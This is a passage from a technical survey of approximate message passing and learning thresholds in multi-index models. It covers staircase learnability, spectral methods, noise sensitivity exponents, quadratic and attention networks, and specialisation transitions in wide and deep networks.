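$$M^{t+1}\approx\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[H(y)\,M^t\,H(y)\big].$$

The overlap grows if $\alpha$ times the largest eigenvalue of this linear map exceeds 1, so $\alpha_c$ is the inverse of that eigenvalue. For $p=1$ this is the earlier formula for the weak-recovery threshold. A direction is *easy* if the overlap along it grows for large enough $\alpha$. If $H(y)v=0$ for every label $y$, the overlap along $v$ does not grow for any $\alpha$, and $v$ is *hard*.

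Troiani and colleagues state this last test with $v^\top H(y)v$ instead, which gives the wrong answer for one of their own examples. With $y=\mathrm{sign}(z_1z_2)$, the label does not affect the average of $z_1^2$ or $z_2^2$, but the average of $z_1z_2$ given the label is $2y/\pi$. Hence

$$H(y)=\frac{2y}{\pi}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The quantity $v^\top Hv$ is zero for $v=(1,0)$ and $v=(0,1)$. These vectors span the whole space, yet both directions are learnable. The linear map multiplies $M$ by $4/\pi^2$ and swaps the two units, so $\alpha_c=\pi^2/4\approx2.47$.

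With three signs, $y=\mathrm{sign}(z_1z_2z_3)$, any two of the signs are still independent fair coin flips given the label, because the third can take whichever value produces that label. Every entry of $H(y)$ is therefore zero and $\alpha_c$ is infinite. The same holds for products of more than three signs. These rules are versions of *sparse parity*, a standard hard problem in computer science, and AMP never learns them from a number of samples proportional to $d$.

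Removing the signs lowers the threshold considerably, to 0.594 for $y=z_1z_2$, because the label's size then carries information about the sizes of $z_1$ and $z_2$. A product of any number of Gaussian sums has a finite threshold for the same reason. The formula is simplest for an average of squares, $y=\frac1p\sum_kz_k^2$. Here $\mathbb{E}[z_k^2|y]=y$, so $H(y)=(y-1)I$. The variance of $y$ is $2/p$, so $\alpha_c=p/2$.

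| Rule | What AMP learns, and when |
|---|---|
| $\sum_k\mathrm{sign}(z_k)$, three units | average direction at any $\alpha>0$, the rest at about 4.3 |
| $\frac1p\sum_kz_k^2$ | all directions from $p/2$ |
| $z_1z_2$ | both directions from 0.594 |
| $\mathrm{sign}(z_1z_2)$ | both directions from $\pi^2/4\approx2.47$ |
| $\mathrm{sign}(z_1z_2z_3)$ | nothing |
| $z_1^2+\mathrm{sign}(z_1z_2z_3)$ | first direction from 0.575, the others from $\pi^2/4$ |

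### Getting started without a hint

Troiani and colleagues prove that $\alpha_c$ is the threshold for AMP when the learner also receives a very noisy copy of the weights. Above $\alpha_c$, however weak this hint is, AMP reaches an overlap that does not depend on the hint's strength, in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the inverse of that strength. Below $\alpha_c$, AMP cannot substantially improve on the hint. Troiani and colleagues conjecture that a random start works just as well and takes order $\log d$ steps. The phase retrieval theorem of Chen and colleagues confirms this for one hidden vector and one output rule, but the conjecture is still open for AMP with several vectors.

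A spectral method needs no hint. Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models*, study the $pd\times pd$ matrix

$$\sum_{\mu=1}^n T(y_\mu)\otimes x_\mu x_\mu^\top,$$

where $T(y)$ is a symmetric $p\times p$ matrix and the symbol $\otimes$ means that each entry of $T(y_\mu)$ multiplies its own copy of $x_\mu x_\mu^\top$. The leading eigenvector has $pd$ entries, which split into $p$ estimates of length $d$. Linearising AMP as for one vector suggests

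$$T(y)=I-\mathbb{E}[zz^\top|\,y]^{-1}.$$

Earlier proofs covered only rules for which the matrices $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top|y]$ have the same eigenvectors for every label, so the problem splits into $p$ separate problems with one vector each. Krzakala and colleagues remove this restriction. They prove that the leading eigenvector has a nonzero overlap with the hidden subspace once the largest eigenvalue separates from the rest. They also prove that no bounded $T$ achieves this at a smaller $\alpha$ than the $T$ derived from AMP. The separation occurs exactly at AMP's $\alpha_c$.

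The proof is difficult because the matrices $T(y_\mu)$ don't commute and can have negative eigenvalues, so the standard theory of sample covariance matrices does not apply. The proof has to show that noise produces no eigenvalue above the main group, because the eigenvector of even one such eigenvalue could replace the informative one.

### Learned directions unlock others

The hardness of a direction can change once AMP has learned a different one. Consider

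$$y=z_1^2+\mathrm{sign}(z_1z_2z_3).$$

At the start, $H(y)$ has a single nonzero entry, in the position of $z_1^2$. The label equals $z_1^2$ plus or minus 1, so it determines the size of $z_1$ less precisely than $z_1^2$ alone would, and the threshold is 0.575 instead of 0.5. The vectors $w^*_2$ and $w^*_3$ are hard to learn at this stage. Once a learner knows $z_1$, it can subtract $z_1^2$ from the label and multiply the remainder by the sign of $z_1$ to get $\mathrm{sign}(z_2z_3)$, which has a threshold of $\pi^2/4$.

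Troiani and colleagues checked these predictions with AMP at $d=500$, averaged over 72 runs. The measured overlaps matched state evolution through both transitions, and the same held for $\mathrm{sign}(z_1z_2)$. In the first stage of a single run at $\alpha=4$, the overlap with $w^*_1$ rose. The error then stayed on a plateau for several iterations until the second stage, when the overlaps with $w^*_2$ and $w^*_3$ rose together and the error fell sharply. The plateau occurs because the overlaps in the second stage also have to grow from order $1/\sqrt d$, so it lasts longer when $d$ is larger.

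Repeating the tests with averages that condition on the current predictions $\omega$ as well as the label shows which directions become learnable next. Some directions then become trivial instead of easy. If the label is $z_1^2+z_2^2+\mathrm{sign}(z_1z_2z_3)$, AMP first learns $w^*_1$ and $w^*_2$. Once the signs of $z_1$ and $z_2$ are roughly known, the label reveals the sign of $z_3$ directly, and AMP learns $w^*_3$ almost immediately, with no second plateau.

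Such chains can have any number of stages. Adding $\mathrm{sign}(z_3z_4z_5)$ to the two-stage rule makes AMP learn $w^*_4$ and $w^*_5$ after $w^*_2$ and $w^*_3$. Troiani and colleagues call a rule *grand-staircase learnable* if repeating the tests eventually reaches every direction. They prove that for large enough $\alpha$, AMP with an arbitrarily weak hint then learns all of them. The three-unit committee whose label is a sum of signs is also grand-staircase learnable. Its first stage learns the average direction for any $\alpha>0$, and its second is the specialisation transition at about 4.3. The simulations of this case used $d=100$.

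The optimality theorem of Celentano and colleagues for first-order methods covers a single hidden vector. Troiani and colleagues argue, with a sketch, that its proof extends to several hidden vectors. If so, these thresholds would also limit gradient descent.

### One pass or repeated batches

Whether gradient descent can learn the same rules depends on whether it reuses its data. In *one-pass* stochastic gradient descent, every step uses a new sample. With the squared loss, the gradient is linear in the label, so at the start the learner can use only correlations between the label itself and polynomials in $z$. The *information exponent* is the lowest degree of a polynomial that correlates with the label. If this exponent is $\ell\ge3$, one-pass gradient descent needs on the order of $d^{\ell-1}$ samples.

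AMP's first step applies the best possible function to each label before correlating it with the input, which can lower the degree. Take

$$y=(z_1^4-6z_1^2+3)+\mathrm{sign}(z_1z_2z_3).$$

The polynomial in brackets has zero correlation with $z_1^2$, and the lowest-degree term that correlates with the label is $z_1z_2z_3$, which has degree 3. One-pass gradient descent therefore needs order $d^2$ samples. Order $d$ samples are enough for AMP, because a very large label implies a large $|z_1|$, which makes the rule a staircase for AMP.

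Reusing the data closes much of this gap. In full-batch gradient descent, as in the earlier calculation, the prediction for each training input depends on that input's own past gradients, which depend on its label. If the hidden units are nonlinear, the second gradient is therefore a nonlinear function of the label, so the algorithm transforms the labels without being designed to. According to Troiani and colleagues, earlier work shows that two full-batch steps on a two-layer network can learn the trivial directions with order $d$ samples if a polynomial transformation of the labels reveals them. For easy directions, gradient methods modified to reuse data succeed with $d$ times a power of $\log d$ samples. Nobody knows whether ordinary gradient descent succeeds with $\alpha_c d$ samples.

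The *generative exponent* is the information exponent after the best transformation of the labels. For a single hidden vector, trivial directions have exponent 1 and easy ones exponent 2. Broad classes of efficient algorithms need on the order of $d$ samples when the exponent is at most 2, and on the order of $d^{k/2}$ when it is a larger number $k$. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends this exponent to several hidden vectors by splitting the hidden subspace into parts that a learner can find one after another. For the product of three signs, every function of the label is uncorrelated with polynomials of degree below 3, but the label does correlate with $z_1z_2z_3$. The exponent is therefore 3, so the number of samples needed is of order $d^{3/2}$, which is 100 times $d$ when $d=10{,}000$.

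### The noise sensitivity exponent

Two even rules with finite thresholds can respond very differently to noise. Suppose

$$y=\sqrt\lambda\,\sigma(z)+\text{Gaussian noise of variance 1},$$

with an even function $\sigma$ and a small signal strength $\lambda$. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, define the *noise sensitivity exponent* $\beta_\star$ as the smallest whole number $\beta\ge1$ for which

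$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)^\beta(z^2-1)\big]\neq0.$$

They prove that AMP's threshold grows like $\lambda^{-\beta_\star}$ as $\lambda\to0$, whereas the best possible estimator always succeeds from $\alpha$ of order $1/\lambda$.

An expansion of the formula for $\alpha_c$ shows where the exponent comes from. In powers of $\sqrt\lambda$, the probability of a label given $z$ is the noise density at $y$ times

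$$\sum_\beta\frac{\lambda^{\beta/2}}{\beta!}\,\mathrm{He}_\beta(y)\,\sigma(z)^\beta,$$

where $\mathrm{He}_\beta$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree $\beta$. Averaging this against $z^2-1$ removes every term before $\beta_\star$. Let $c$ be the average $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^{\beta_\star}(z^2-1)]$. Since $\mathrm{He}_\beta(y)$ has mean square $\beta!$ under the noise, squaring the first surviving term and averaging over labels gives

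$$\alpha_c\approx\frac{\beta_\star!}{c^2\,\lambda^{\beta_\star}}.$$

For a quadratic rule, $\sigma=(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$, the exponent is 1 and $\alpha_c\approx1/(2\lambda)$. The quartic polynomial $z^4-6z^2+3$, also scaled to variance 1, has exponent 2, with $c=8$ and $\alpha_c\approx1/(32\lambda^2)$. If the signal is ten times weaker, AMP needs about 10 times as much data for the quadratic rule and about 100 times as much for the quartic one. The information limit rises only tenfold for both. Most even functions have exponent 1 or 2. Larger exponents require careful tuning of the function, and Defilippis and colleagues show that no polynomial of degree below 20 has one.

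The same exponent governs wide networks, because the other hidden units act as noise for a learner trying to find one of them. Let

$$y=\frac1{\sqrt p}\sum_{k=1}^p\sigma(z_k)+\text{Gaussian noise}.$$

For unit 1, the sum over the other $p-1$ units is nearly Gaussian, and the signal strength is $\lambda=1/p$. For even $\sigma$, Defilippis and colleagues prove that AMP finds the units only when $\alpha$ is of order $p^{\beta_\star}$. According to a non-rigorous replica calculation, the best possible estimator needs $\alpha$ of order $p$.

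For functions that are not even, AMP generally learns the average direction first, and the results on specialisation are also not rigorous. With $\beta_\star=1$, AMP specialises at $\alpha$ of order $p$. With a larger exponent, it fails to specialise whenever $\alpha$ grows more slowly than $p^{3/2}$, and it is not known whether the true order is $p^{\beta_\star}$. Sign units would be a difficult case for such a formula because their exponent is infinite, since every odd power of a sign is an odd function and every even power is 1. Yet the two- and three-unit committees above specialise at finite $\alpha$, after AMP has learned the average direction.

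### Structure that principal component analysis misses

Hidden directions can also unlock one another in data without labels. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, generate each input as

$$x_\mu=\lambda_\mu\frac{u^*}{\sqrt d}+S\Big(\nu_\mu\frac{v^*}{\sqrt d}+\text{noise}\Big),$$

with two hidden vectors $u^*$ and $v^*$ and two random factors $\lambda_\mu$ and $\nu_\mu$ for each sample. The matrix $S$ shrinks the data along $v^*$ until their variance there is the same as in a direction of pure noise. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) looks for directions of unusually large variance, so it can find $u^*$ but not $v^*$, as long as the two factors are uncorrelated.

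The factors are uncorrelated but not independent. In the main example, $\lambda$ is a standard Gaussian, and $\nu$ is $-\sqrt2$ if $|\lambda|$ is below its median and $+\sqrt2$ otherwise. Conde Mendes and colleagues call the smallest $k$ with $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^k\nu]\ne0$ the *correlation exponent*. It is 2 here, because $\mathbb{E}[\lambda\nu]=0$ but $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2\nu]\ne0$.

AMP finds both vectors from the same threshold, $\alpha=1/\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]^2$, whenever the correlation exponent is finite and at least 2. The derivation linearises state evolution and is not fully rigorous. PCA can also find $u^*$ from this threshold. As in the staircase, finding $u^*$ helps the learner find $v^*$. An overlap with $u^*$ gives a rough estimate of each sample's $\lambda_\mu$, and $\lambda_\mu^2$ predicts $\nu_\mu$, so the learner can average the samples with weights that bring out $v^*$.

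An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to reproduce its own input through a narrow middle layer. The simplest one has a single hidden unit,

$$\hat x=\frac{w}{\sqrt d}\,\sigma(s),\qquad s=\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt d},$$

and training minimises $|x-\hat x|^2$. With a linear $\sigma$ the best $w$ is the leading principal component, so the network misses $v^*$. For a nonlinear $\sigma$ and $|w|^2=d$, expanding the square shows that the part of the loss that depends on $w$ is the average of $\sigma(s)^2-2s\,\sigma(s)$. The shape of this function determines what gradient descent can learn:

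- If the correlation exponent is 2, its Hermite expansion needs a term of degree 3.
- If the correlation exponent is 3, it needs a term of degree 4.

In both cases it also needs a degree-2 term of the right sign, so that the overlap with $u^*$ starts to grow. Since tanh is odd, $\sigma(s)^2-2s\,\sigma(s)$ is even and has no degree-3 term. For the rectified linear unit, the function is $-s^2$ for positive $s$ and zero otherwise, so it has a degree-3 term but no degree-4 term.

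| Activation | Learns $v^*$ at exponent 2 | Learns $v^*$ at exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | no | no |
| Rectified linear | yes | not always |
| tanh | not always | yes |
| Sigmoid, ELU, GELU, Swish | yes | yes |

Here "not always" means that gradient descent misses $v^*$ for some distributions of the two factors. The predictions are for gradient descent on the average loss over all possible data, run for a time of order $\log d$.

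For the example with exponent 2, Conde Mendes and colleagues also trained autoencoders on finite data sets with $d=2{,}000$ and averaged the results over 30 runs. Rectified linear and ELU units learned $v^*$ from a number of samples proportional to $d$, while linear units and a stretched tanh did not, which agrees with a replica calculation. The nonlinear networks needed more samples than PCA to find $u^*$. AMP, run at $d=10{,}000$, matched the overlaps predicted for the best possible estimator.

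The networks that learned more had a higher loss on new data. For a given direction $w$, the linear network computes the projection of $x$ onto $w$, which is the best reconstruction along that direction, so no nonlinear network of this kind can have a lower loss. But the linear network's weights do no better than chance at predicting the sign of $x\cdot v^*$, while the nonlinear networks that found $v^*$ do clearly better. With enough samples, the rectified linear network also predicts this sign more accurately than the ELU network, despite having a higher test loss.

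## Wide networks, deep networks and attention

The networks in the previous section have a few hidden units, however many inputs they take. Practical networks often have about as many hidden units as inputs. Let the number of hidden units be $p=\kappa d$, with $\kappa$ fixed as $d$ grows. The network then has $\kappa d^2$ weights, and learning them takes on the order of $d^2$ samples, so for these wide models $\alpha$ stands for $n/d^2$ instead of $n/d$. Hugo Cui and colleagues argued in 2023, using the replica method, that when $n$ is proportional to $d$, no method predicts the labels generated by a wide network better than linear regression.

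The overlap matrix $M$ now has $\kappa^2d^2$ entries, whereas the state evolution theorems for several weight vectors assume a fixed number. Dropping the small entries is not safe. Two unrelated units have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$, but there are order $d^2$ such pairs, so their squared overlaps add up to order $d$, the same order as the total for $p$ well-matched pairs.

### Quadratic units

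The problem simplifies when every hidden unit squares its weighted sum. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, study the label

$$y=\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^p z_k^2=x^\top S^*x,\qquad S^*=\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^p w^*_kw_k^{*\top}=\frac1pW^{*\top}W^*,$$

where the rows of $W^*$ are the teacher's weight vectors, with standard Gaussian entries. The label depends on the weights only through the $d\times d$ matrix $S^*$, and it is linear in $S^*$. Rotating the $p$ weight vectors among themselves leaves $S^*$ unchanged, so no amount of data reveals the individual units. The useful overlap is a single number again, $q=\mathrm{Tr}(\hat SS^*)/d$, where $\hat S$ is the estimate of $S^*$.

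Subtracting the average label and rescaling gives, up to terms that vanish as $d$ grows,

$$\tilde y_\mu=\sqrt d\,(y_\mu-1)=\mathrm{Tr}(Z_\mu S^*),\qquad Z_\mu=\sqrt d\Big(x_\mu x_\mu^\top-\frac Id\Big).$$

This is linear regression with a matrix in place of the weight vector. If each $z_k$ also carries Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$, the labels $\tilde y_\mu$ have noise of variance $\tilde\Delta=2\Delta(2+\Delta)/\kappa$.

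Unlike in the earlier regressions, the entries of $Z_\mu$ are dependent, because they are products of inputs. But $\mathrm{Tr}(Z_\mu S)$ is a sum of many small terms and is close to Gaussian for any $S$ without very large eigenvalues, so Maillard and colleagues treat each $Z_\mu$ as an independent copy of the symmetric Gaussian matrix $A$ from earlier sections. The entries of $S^*$ are also dependent, which calls for a denoiser that acts on the whole matrix.

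### A denoiser for eigenvalues

For linear outputs the algorithm, which Maillard and colleagues call GAMP-RIE, has the same three lines as AMP for ordinary regression:

$$v^t_\mu=\tilde y_\mu-\mathrm{Tr}(Z_\mu\hat S^t)+b_tv^{t-1}_\mu,\qquad R^t=\hat S^t+\frac{1}{2\alpha d}\sum_\mu v^t_\mu Z_\mu,\qquad \hat S^{t+1}=\eta(R^t;\tau_t^2).$$

The reading $R^t$ behaves like $S^*+\tau_tA$. The prior on $S^*$ favours no direction, so the best denoiser keeps the eigenvectors of $R^t$ and changes only its eigenvalues. Joël Bun and colleagues derived the rule in 2016. If $\varrho$ is the density of the eigenvalues of $R^t$ for large $d$, each eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes

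$$\lambda-2\tau_t^2\,h(\lambda),\qquad h(\lambda)=\int\frac{\varrho(s)}{\lambda-s}\,ds,$$

with the integral taken as a principal value. The eigenvalues of a noisy matrix repel one another, so noise spreads them out. The function $h$ measures the net push on an eigenvalue from all the others, and the denoiser moves the eigenvalue back.

When $S^*$ is a symmetric Gaussian matrix with entries of variance $\sigma^2/d$, the density is a semicircle and $h(\lambda)=\lambda/(2\sigma^2+2\tau_t^2)$. The denoiser then multiplies every eigenvalue by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau_t^2)$, the same factor that shrinks a single Gaussian weight.

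With $E_t=|\hat S^t-S^*|^2/d$, summing squares over all entries, state evolution is

$$\tau_t^2=\frac{\tilde\Delta+2E_t}{4\alpha},\qquad E_{t+1}=\tau_t^2-\frac{4\pi^2}{3}\tau_t^4\int\varrho(s)^3ds.$$

The Onsager coefficient is $b_t=2E_t/(\tilde\Delta+2E_{t-1})$. The recursion still tracks only one number, although the unknown has order $d^2$ entries. Without data, the best estimate is the identity matrix, whose error is $1/\kappa$, so $\kappa E$ is the error relative to that of the best estimate without data.

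State evolution can be checked by hand for very wide networks. When $\kappa$ is large, $S^*$ is close to the identity plus a symmetric Gaussian matrix with $\sigma^2=1/\kappa$. Without noise, the fixed point then satisfies $E=\sigma^2\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ with $\tau^2=E/(2\alpha)$, which gives $\kappa E=1-2\alpha$. The error falls linearly in $\alpha$ and reaches zero at $\alpha=1/2$, where there are as many samples as the $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries of a symmetric matrix.

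For any width, the noiseless error reaches zero at

$$\alpha=\kappa-\frac{\kappa^2}2\ \text{ if }\kappa\le1,\qquad \alpha=\frac12\ \text{ if }\kappa\ge1.$$

The first expression also counts unknowns. There are $pd$ weights, minus the $p(p-1)/2$ rotations among the units that leave the labels unchanged.

In narrow networks ($\kappa\to0$), the natural variable is $a=n/(pd)$, the number of samples per weight. The relative error stays at 1 until $a=1/2$, then follows $4a(1-a)$ and reaches zero at $a=1$. The error starts to fall at the same threshold as for an average of $p$ squares in the previous section, where AMP needed $n=pd/2$ samples.

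### What is proved, and what gradient descent reaches

Maillard and colleagues derived the optimal error with the replica method and sketched a proof that rested on two conjectures. Xu, Maillard and colleagues (2025) proved the result in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*. They show that replacing each $Z_\mu$ with a Gaussian matrix leaves the limiting free entropy unchanged, then adapt the continuous-path argument for generalised linear models to a prior on matrices. The theorem requires $\kappa\neq1$ and a little extra noise on the labels. It also covers rectangular matrices, including a model of regression on sequences whose unknown is a product of two matrices.

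The theorem does not cover GAMP-RIE. State evolution has been proved for non-separable denoisers with Gaussian data, and Maillard and colleagues assume that it carries over to the actual $Z_\mu$. In simulations with $\kappa=1/2$, the algorithm closely matched the predicted optimal error at $d=100$ and $d=200$, with and without noise. State evolution converged to the optimal fixed point in every case they evaluated, so they found no hard phase, although phase retrieval with a single hidden unit has one.

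They also trained the same network by gradient descent on the squared error. Without noise and at $\kappa=1/2$, a single run from a random start ended with almost exactly twice the optimal error. Averaging the results from 64 random starts reduced the error to the optimal value. A single posterior sample also has twice the optimal error, so Maillard and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent samples from the posterior here, even though its loss is not convex. Their heuristic explanation for the effect of averaging is that the data determine only part of $S$, and each run adds an arbitrary matrix in the directions the data leave free, which averaging removes.

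When the labels are noisy, averaged gradient descent no longer matches the optimum. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 in each hidden unit, it is close to optimal when samples are few and clearly worse when they are many. Above $\alpha\approx0.3$, gradient descent reaches the same function from every initialization, so averaging has no effect.

### Attention layers

A *transformer*, the kind of network behind current language models, processes a sequence of vectors called *tokens*. Each attention layer computes a score for every pair of tokens and uses the scores as weights for mixing the tokens together. Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models*, apply the matrix reduction to these scores. For tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ with independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/d$, the score is

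$$h_{ab}=\sqrt d\Big(x_a^\top S^*x_b-\delta_{ab}\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,S^*}{d}\Big),$$

where $\delta_{ab}$ is 1 if $a=b$ and 0 otherwise. An *attention-indexed model* is any rule whose label is a function of the scores, with one matrix $S^*$ per layer. In practice, attention computes scores from two weight matrices, called keys and queries. Here the two are equal, so $S^*$ is proportional to $W^{*\top}W^*$ as before, now scaled so that the error without data is 1 and $Q=\mathrm{Tr}(S^{*2})/d=1+\kappa$. The width is $\kappa d$, and the number of tokens $T$ stays fixed. With one token, one layer and a linear output, this is the quadratic network.

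Each sample now contains $T(T+1)/2$ different scores, and each score has its own matrix $Z_{\mu,ab}$, built from the symmetrised product of tokens $a$ and $b$. For one layer, AMP is

$$\omega^t_{\mu,ab}=\mathrm{Tr}(Z_{\mu,ab}\hat S^t)-V^tg^{t-1}_{\mu,ab},\qquad r_t=\frac{4\alpha}n\sum_\mu\sum_{a\le b}\big(g^t_{\mu,ab}\big)^2,$$

$$R^t=\hat S^t+\frac{2}{d\,r_t}\sum_\mu\sum_{a\le b}g^t_{\mu,ab}Z_{\mu,ab},\qquad \hat S^{t+1}=\eta(R^t;1/r_t).$$

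The corrections $g^t_\mu$ come from the usual output function, applied to all scores of a sample jointly because the label ties them together. State evolution is

$$r_t=4\alpha\,\mathbb E\sum_{a\le b}g_{{\rm out},ab}^2,\qquad V^t=2(Q-q_t),\qquad q_{t+1}=Q-F(1/r_t),$$

where $F(\tau^2)$ is the error of the eigenvalue denoiser at noise variance $\tau^2$.

If the label is the *softmax* of each row of scores, which exponentiates the entries and divides them by their sum, the equations have a simple solution. The softmax determines each row up to an added constant. Since the score matrix is symmetric, all rows must share the same constant, so exactly one number per sample is lost. At the fixed point

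$$r=\frac{\alpha(T^2+T-2)}{Q-q},$$

and perfect recovery starts at $2/(T^2+T-2)$ times the threshold for quadratic networks. For $\kappa=1/2$ this is $\alpha=0.1875$ with two tokens and $0.075$ with three. The threshold does not depend on the softmax's temperature, which controls how strongly the largest score dominates. With two tokens, the lost number raises the data requirement by half.

In the *hardmax* limit, the label records only the position of the largest entry in each row. Boncoraglio and colleagues solve this case for two tokens. The error is positive at every finite $\alpha$ and falls roughly like $1/\alpha$, as expected when each label carries a few bits. For narrow layers, no estimator improves on the estimate made without data until the number of samples reaches 0.563 times the number of weights.

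The replica method gives the optimal error, but without a proof. AMP reaches this error whenever the fixed-point equations have a single solution. AMP runs at $d=100$ agreed well with the predictions for hardmax and for softmax with two and three tokens. Gradient descent on the softmax model behaved as it did for quadratic networks without noise. Single runs had higher error than optimal, averaging over initializations removed the gap, and both appeared to recover $S^*$ at the predicted threshold. Several wide layers are harder to handle because the denoiser must clean several matrices whose noise is correlated. This step has no exact formula, but low-degree polynomials of the matrices can approximate it.

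### Deep attention with narrow layers

Deep attention networks can be analyzed if each layer has only a few weight vectors. An attention layer replaces each token with a mixture of tokens, so the weighted sums of the mixed tokens are mixtures of the original weighted sums. Repeating this argument for each layer shows that the network's output depends on the input only through the weighted sums of the original tokens with the weight vectors of all layers. Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, call such a rule a *sequence multi-index model*, meaning a multi-index model that applies the same weight vectors to every token. As before, $n$ is proportional to $d$. GAMP for several hidden vectors still applies, except that the update of the shared weights adds up the corrections from all tokens of a sample.

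For two layers with one weight vector each and two tokens, the theory predicts that AMP learns the second layer once $n/d$ exceeds about 0.14, and the first only above about 0.79. The first layer affects the output only by changing which mixtures the second layer compares. This predicted order resembles the staircases of the previous section, with layers in place of hidden directions. As with other even rules, the thresholds assume that AMP is given an arbitrarily weak hint about the weights.

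AMP runs at $d=1{,}000$ matched the predicted overlaps. Starting with strong knowledge of the weights led to the same fixed point, which suggests that AMP is optimal in this model. Troiani and colleagues outline proofs of state evolution and of the best possible error. The second proof assumes that the optimisation problem defining this error has one solution.

The same order appears over time. In one run at $n/d=1.2$, AMP found the second layer within a few iterations and began to learn the first only after about ten. Stochastic gradient descent that used each batch three times also learned the second layer first, at $n/d=15$. With three layers, the last has the lowest threshold and the other two share a higher one. Troiani and colleagues also trained a small transformer to classify real questions. Its layers settled one after another too, but in the opposite order, so the Gaussian model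 explains the separation between layers better than their order.

### Inferring hidden layers when the weights are known

An older form of AMP for deep networks solves a different problem. Andre Manoel, Florent Krzakala, Marc Mézard and Lenka Zdeborová introduced *multi-layer AMP* in 2017. Given known, random weight matrices and a single long output vector, the algorithm estimates the input and the values of all hidden units. This is useful for recovering a signal from a distorted version of it when a known network describes what the signal looks like.

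Each hidden unit receives information from two sides. The layer below supplies a Gaussian belief about its weighted sum $z$, with mean $\omega$ and variance $V$. The layer above supplies a noisy reading $R$ of its value, with signal-to-noise ratio $r$. For a unit that outputs $\mathrm{sign}(z)$, the estimate of its value is

$$\tanh\left(rR+\frac12\log\frac{\Phi(\omega/\sqrt V)}{\Phi(-\omega/\sqrt V)}\right).$$

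With $\omega=0$ this is the denoiser for a $\pm1$ weight, and with $r=0$ it is the posterior-averaged prediction of a sign label. The algorithm passes the estimate up as a denoiser's output. It passes the matching estimate of $z$, minus $\omega$ and divided by $V$, down as an output function's correction. State evolution has one overlap per layer, and the graph-based theorem described earlier covers it for Gaussian weights. Alyson Fletcher, Sundeep Rangan and Philip Schniter replaced the updates with those of VAMP and proved state evolution for the resulting algorithm, *multi-layer VAMP*, with orthogonally invariant weight matrices.

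When the weights must be learned, the inputs are known but the weights and every sample's hidden values are not, so from the second layer on, each weighted sum involves products of two unknowns. AMP with coordinatewise messages has not worked even for the simpler task of recovering a wide product of matrices from a noisy copy. According to *Statistical physics of deep learning*, the algorithms proposed for this task do not converge properly or match their own theory. A probable cause is that the entries of such a matrix remain correlated under the posterior, whereas belief propagation treats them as independent.

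### Learning the weights of wide and deep perceptrons

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, extended the theory of wide networks beyond quadratic units, and *Statistical physics of deep learning* carries it to several layers. The label of the two-layer network is

$$y=\frac1{\sqrt p}\sum_{k=1}^pv_k\,\sigma(z_k)+\text{noise},$$

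with output weights $v_k$. The learner may treat these as known, since there are only $p$ of them against order $d^2$ samples.

Expanding $\sigma$ in Hermite polynomials splits the problem into parts. The degree-1 part depends on one vector, $\sum_kv_kw^*_k$, which order $d^2$ samples determine completely. The degree-2 part depends on the matrix $\sum_kv_kw^*_kw_k^{*\top}$, as in a quadratic network. Each part of degree $\ell\ge3$ depends on the sum of the $\ell$-th powers of the overlaps between units. The order $d^2$ unrelated pairs together contribute at most order $\sqrt d$ to this sum, which is negligible compared with the contribution of the $p$ matched pairs. These higher-degree parts therefore help only if individual units align with the teacher's.

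If all $v_k=1$ and the degree-2 part is absent, the optimal squared error, without the label noise, is

$$g(1)-g(Q),\qquad g(x)=\sum_{\ell\ge3}c_\ell^2\,x^\ell,$$

where $c_\ell^2$ is the share of the variance of $\sigma(z)$ at degree $\ell$ and $Q$ is now the overlap of matched units. For $\sigma(z)=\tanh(2z)$, $g(1)$ is about 0.104, or 16% of the variance of the output. The error stays at that value while $Q=0$. At a critical $\alpha$, the optimal solution jumps to a specialised one with $Q>0$ and a much smaller error. Rectified linear units have a degree-2 part, so their error also falls before the jump. Before it, the error does not depend on whether the weights are Gaussian or $\pm1$.

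Unequal output weights split the transition, because units with larger $|v_k|$ affect the label more and specialise first. There are two transitions if $|v_k|$ takes two values, and an infinite sequence of them if it has a continuous distribution.

Efficient algorithms often miss the specialised solution. An extended GAMP-RIE uses only the degree-1 and degree-2 parts, and its error follows the unspecialised branch at every $\alpha$. *Statistical physics of deep learning* also reports that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for sampling from the posterior, stayed on the specialised branch when started at the teacher's weights. When started at random with discrete output weights, it stalled at the error of the unspecialised solution, and the time to escape grew exponentially with $d$. The optimiser Adam showed the same slowdown. For Gaussian output weights, the experiments did not settle whether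 specialisation is hard.

None of these formulas has a complete proof. They come from the replica method and the assumption that the outputs of posterior samples on a new input are jointly Gaussian. This assumption held closely in simulations at $d=300$. For two-layer networks without a degree-2 part, the group conjectures that the formula is exact and has a partial proof. With a degree-2 part, the formula may be only an approximation. For purely quadratic units with $\kappa$ below about 1, the numerical solution shows specialisation, which the proved formula rules out. The two free entropies differ by at most about 1%, so numerical error may explain the discrepancy.

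With two hidden layers, the learner can partly recover the product of the two weight matrices before it recovers either factor. The first layer specialises before the second, which needs more data. For three or more layers, the theory covers only activations without parts of degree 0, 1 or 2, and all layers then specialise together. The covariance between the outputs of the student and the teacher is a nested function of the layers' overlaps, which for three layers and equal output weights is

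$$g\big(Q_3\,g(Q_2\,g(Q_1))\big).$$

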